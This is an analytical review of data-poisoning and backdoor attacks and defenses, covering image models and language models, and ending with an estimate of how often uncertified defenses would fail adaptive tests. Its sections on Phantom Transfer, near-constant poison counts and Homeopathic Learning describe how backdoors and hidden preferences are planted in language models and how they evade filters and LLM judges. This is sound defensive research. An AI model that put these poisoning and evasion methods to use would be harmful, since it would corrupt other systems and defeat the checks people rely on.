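Re-evaluating the backdoor defenses of 2021 to 2023 would almost certainly cost more in labor than in computing. Tramèr and colleagues needed four people and two months for thirteen evasion defenses, or at most about 0.6 months of one person's work for each. At that rate, the 90 backdoor defenses would keep one person busy for more than four and a half years. At four days per defense, the computing would take 360 days on one processor. Muhamed and colleagues priced their processor time at between one and two dollars an hour, so the total would be roughly $9,000 to $17,000. Both estimates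 are crude, and the computing estimate assumes small images and 50 ideas per defense. But even if the computing cost several times as much, people's time would be the larger expense, and agents could save most of that time.

If agents can produce ideas almost for free, researchers have no reason to stop at 50. At the speeds estimated earlier, trying 500 ideas would take about six and a half hours on an evasion defense and five to six weeks on a backdoor filter, although using more processors would shorten the filter tests for the same money. Agents might therefore break evasion defenses faster than poisoning defenses, and the gap in the number broken could grow before it shrinks. This is a guess based on how much computing it takes to check each idea.

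Repaired models would be a sensible place to start, because an agent can test them without training anything. It can search for a trigger that reactivates an old backdoor, though it would have to run the same search on clean models to account for ordinary evasion.

Someone would also have to write the rules for attacking each poisoning defense. *AutoAdvExBench* can score attacks automatically because its evasion defenses share a few standard limits on how far each pixel may change. Poisoning defenses need longer rules, with limits on such things as how many examples the agent may alter. Without that limit, the agent could get a high score by poisoning half the dataset, and the defense's designers would be right to ignore the result.

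## Evidence on whether poisoning defenses are sturdier

There is a serious case that most poisoning defenses are good, in which case even a full re-evaluation would break few of them. Unlike an adversarial example, poison has to work after a training run that someone else controls, on a network the attacker has never seen. Whatever the attacker does to hide the poison may also weaken it.

### Attacks that fail when the training changes

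Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four published poisoning attacks under roughly the conditions their designers had used, then changed one condition at a time. In the original setups, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. The success rate of feature collision, the strongest, fell from 92% to 51% when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which is standard practice. The same change cut a related attack's success rate from 88% to 19%. One backdoor attack worked only 18% of the time on a more common type of network. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

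None of these changes is a defense. People make them to get better accuracy, and they happen to disrupt the poison.

The team then ran six attacks under the same rules. With 500 poisoned images and a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time.

Attacks this weak make defenses look strong. One of the six attacks succeeded 2.67% of the time, so against a useless defense it would fail in all of 20 trials with probability 0.9733²⁰, or about 58%. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time, so its chance of failing all 20 is only about 0.2%.

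Some defenses also change how the network trains. These changes may disrupt a fragile attack, just as random cropping does, and only an adaptive attack can show whether the protection lasts.

The fragility of poisoning attacks helps anyone who trains a model, but it protects undefended models too, so it doesn't show that the defenses add much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) accepts that the test setup matters a great deal, but argues that poisoning remains a danger because current attacks still work in many setups and stronger adaptive ones may follow.

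### Easy targets and hard ones

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, got a much higher average success rate from gradient matching, 79%. They attacked 100 pictures of airplanes, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, and repeated every attempt eight times. The difference from 26% is probably partly because their attacker knew the victim's type of network, whereas Schwarzschild's team averaged over three types and showed the attacker only one.

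The average of 79% describes few of the individual cases. In 59% of them the attack worked all eight times, and in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict which pictures would be hard to poison by training clean networks and recording how consistently they classified each picture correctly. Among the airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified pictures and 94% on the least. (The method did not work reliably on TinyImageNet.)

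Xu and colleagues use "worst case" to mean the pictures that are hardest to poison, on which the attack is weaker than its average suggests. That is the right test of a claim that an attack is powerful, but for a defense the worst case is the pictures that are easiest to poison. If a defense cuts the average success rate to 10%, the attack might succeed 10% of the time on every picture, or every time on one picture in ten and never on the rest. An attacker who can choose among many pictures would look for the ones on which the attack always succeeds, and an average over random targets doesn't show whether there are any.

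### Hiding a backdoor and keeping it

An attacker may have to choose between a backdoor that is hard to find and one that is hard to remove. Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured both properties. (Muhamed and colleagues' paper of 2026 has almost the same title but is unrelated.)

They measure detectability as the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1. They measure robustness as the attack success rate that remains after the defender repairs the model without lowering its accuracy by more than two percentage points.

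Adding poison made a backdoor work better, but also made it easier to detect:

| Training images | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poison also made the backdoor harder to repair, but repair was easy when there was little poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method retrains the model on a small amount of trusted data while pushing its internal representations away from the old ones. With trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it cut the success rate of each of the six attacks they tested to 4% or less. Qi and colleagues had designed two of those attacks to get past filters such as SPECTRE, so a backdoor that evades filters can still be easy to repair.

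Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed two attacks against their own defenses. The first, which altered only the training data, still worked at least 35% of the time after the repair, but the detector found it easily. In the second, the attacker controlled the whole training process, and the backdoor worked at least 75% of the time after the repair, with a detectability no higher than 0.66. They found no data-only attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

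This is some of the best evidence that poisoning defenses can be sturdy, but it supports combining defenses more than using any single one. Most published defenses either detect poisoning or repair its effects, and the repair method here failed against both adaptive attacks. The evidence also comes from only one attempt to avoid the trade-off through data alone, by the people who had proposed the defenses.

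Older repair methods did much worse in the same experiments. With the same 1% of trusted data, BadNets still worked 98% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation and 69% of the time after Fine-Pruning. Simply retraining with a penalty on large weights brought its success rate down to 13%. Each figure comes from a single run by researchers who designed a rival method, but they had searched for good settings for every defense. BadNets is the oldest backdoor attack in common use, so two of these methods did badly even though the attacker had not adapted to them.

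### An attacker who knows the filter

*TraceGuard* uses the same trade-off to filter data. It is based on the argument that a small number of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, and that this shared push should leave patterns in the data. The filter works on collections of images with captions or other text. It ranks the examples by six measures, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and looks for examples near the top of several rankings.

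Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The designers then tested it against adaptive attacks that varied the images, the wording, or both.

For an attack called BadCLIP++, changing both cut the share of poison that the filter caught to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate on an undefended model from 87.40% to 8.07%. When the attacker changed only the wording, the filter still caught every poisoned example.

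The Text-Guided Backdoor adapted more successfully. With just two alternative wordings, the filter caught only 12.67% of its poison, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. That is roughly half the 31% or so that the original version achieved with no filter. This attack could therefore still do real damage while evading the filter, whereas the other became nearly useless. Evasion tends to weaken an attack, but the effect varies, and an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best.

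The filter also had weaknesses that didn't depend on an attacker adapting to it. It missed the poison at all four poisoning rates the team tested below 5%, and it threw away 5% to 20% of the data in collections with no poison. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, it removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still worked 94% of the time.

### A guarantee by majority vote

The sturdiness of some defenses doesn't depend on who has tested them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a certified defense that works by voting.

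The defender uses a fixed rule to sort the training examples into k groups. Each example's group depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different group. The defender trains a separate network on each group, and all k networks vote on each test input. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

If the winning class gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the result cannot change unless the attacker makes more than

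r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The difference is halved because each corrupted network can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. (Ties go to the class with the lower number. If that would be the runner-up, the formula counts one extra vote for it.)

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of a cat, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 spread over other classes. Then r = ⌊18/2⌋ = 9. Nine poisoned images, each in a different group, could switch nine votes from "cat" to "dog" and tie the count at 21 to 21. "Cat" would still win, because ties go to the class with the lower number and CIFAR-10 numbers cats before dogs. A tenth poisoned image in another group could make it 20 to 22. If all ten landed in the same group, they could change only one vote.

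The proof makes no assumption about how clever the attacker is, or how much computing time they have. It holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee is small and costs a lot of accuracy:

| Training images | Networks | Changes that at least half of test images provably withstand | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
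| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 network trains on only about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and adding more groups makes the networks even worse. Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so nine changes cover only four altered images, whereas the usual gradient-matching test alters 500.

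The proof doesn't cover attacks that exceed the guaranteed number of poisoned examples, so the defense may hold or fail against them. It also covers only changes to the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof covers backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't work as an evasion attack on networks trained without poison. The proof also requires training to give the same result every time from the same data, so Levine and Feizi had to sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

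Later methods improved on these figures, but there may be a limit to how many poisoned examples any defense can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N/n would be 50 for a network that needs 1,000. Voting among 50 networks can guarantee robustness to at most 25 changes.

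Nobody can break a certified defense within its stated limits if its proof is correct, so these defenses won't appear on any list of breaks. But they can't explain much of the difference between poisoning and evasion, because evasion has certified defenses too, and the 2018 team left those out of the set it tested.

### Telling the filter what to look for

The clearest evidence against filtering comes from *Phantom Transfer*, in which Draganov and colleagues gave the defender advantages that no real defender would have. Their poison is a set of short, ordinary-looking answers from a model told to favor a certain person, country or religion. A second model fine-tuned on these answers comes to favor the same target, even though the team first removed every answer that seemed to refer to it.

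The count of eleven data-level defenses includes a control that removed 10% of the data at random. In the main comparison, no filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers, and the filters flagged clean data at about the same rate. One filter was a language model that was given the target, a description of how the attack worked, and the name of the model that had written the answers. The same kind of filter, given similar information, had caught every poisoned example in four other attacks.

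With the United Kingdom as the target, the poisoned GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favorite in 50% of answers after random removal and in 56% after filtering by the fully informed judge. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE didn't stop the attack either.

Rewriting every answer with another model did more than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four targets, for example from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan. For the fourth, the UK, the rate rose from 36% to 52%. Filtering with a classifier trained on actual examples of the poison stopped the attack completely for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

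These are failures of general methods, and most would not count as strict breaks. In the main experiments, all of the training data was poisoned. A filter such as Activation Clustering looks for a poisoned minority among clean examples, and its designers never claimed it works without a clean majority. In smaller tests with some clean data, the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell. But when the team planted a backdoor with half of the data clean, the backdoor survived both the informed judge and the rewriting.

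Checking the finished model worked better than checking the data. When the team asked the poisoned models about their preferences, a language model judge flagged something odd in 100% of the standard attacks, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective against the backdoored models, whose preference appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned the trigger.

### Clean data as protection

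Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether large amounts of clean data dilute poison, as many people expected. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it. Those documents planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

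The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues tested no filters, so their result does not break a defense, but it does raise the standard a filter has to meet. If a filter for text caught 98.4% of the poison, as TraceGuard did on average for images with text, an attacker would need to plant about 15,600 documents for 250 to get through. That is a lot for one person to write but not much on the scale of the web. A vote among models would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text, to guarantee protection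 against 250 added documents.

In a separate experiment, further training on only clean text did gradually weaken a backdoor that switched the model's language. The team didn't test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and earlier studies of that question had conflicting results.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for no other prompts.

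Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together, so the network can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes the German to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. In the model, the strength of the backdoor is

1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. This is close to the experiment, but the team chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not a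 test of the theory.

They found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A corner patch made the network misclassify 10% of digits from classes whose training images never had the patch. After they added 9,000 clean digits to the training data, the patch made it misclassify 61%.

A company that checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, mix the dataset with its own data, and end up with a working backdoor. But the clean data has to resemble the poison. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions made the German disappear. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments covered only two small language models, and none tested a defense designed with this effect in mind.

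### How often a serious test would succeed

The evidence on both sides bears on what share of uncertified poisoning defenses would fail a serious test, meaning an adaptive attack by outsiders that stays within the defense's threat model. A defense fails if it proves clearly weaker than its designers reported, even if it still has some effect.

The graph study is the best starting point because its team chose the defenses in advance. All seven failed, which would happen about once in 78,000 tries if the true failure rate were 20%. Image and text defenses could be sturdier than graph defenses, but they would have to be very different for their failure rate to be as low as 20%.

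Other studies in which attackers beat every defense they tested are weaker evidence. Koh and colleagues beat all five filters they tested, and Qi and colleagues beat all four. But in each study the defenses were closely related, and the attackers might not have published if they had failed. *Phantom Transfer* reports several more defense failures, but they all come from a single attack under conditions that favored it.

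Unpublished failed attacks could mean that defenses break much less often than these records suggest, except in one group. Researchers broke three of the six uncertified backdoor defenses that leading conferences published before 2021. If all three breaks count, at least half of this group failed, even if attackers tried the other three and gave up without publishing. The share could be higher if nobody seriously tried to break those three.

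Of the 90 defenses from 2021 to 2023, two to eight are known to have been broken, so the share that can be broken is at least 2% to 9%. If the true share were 20%, four of the tested defenses would have survived for every one that failed. There would then have been 8 to 32 serious attacks that failed and went unpublished. Eight is easy to believe, but 32 is harder because few people have much reason to start such work.

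Designers publish some of the attacks that their defenses survive. The defenses from Geiping's and Liu's teams mostly held up, TraceGuard gave mixed results, and Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method failed. These tests suggest a lower failure rate than the graph study does, but designers tend to stop testing too early, as the broken evasion defenses of 2020 showed.

A reasonable estimate is that about 70% of uncertified poisoning defenses would fail a serious test, though 40% to 90% is defensible. The comparable figure for evasion defenses is 94% (30 of 32). If researchers had tested equal numbers of each, a 70% failure rate would have produced about a quarter fewer breaks for poisoning than for evasion, and a 40% rate would have produced a little under half as many.
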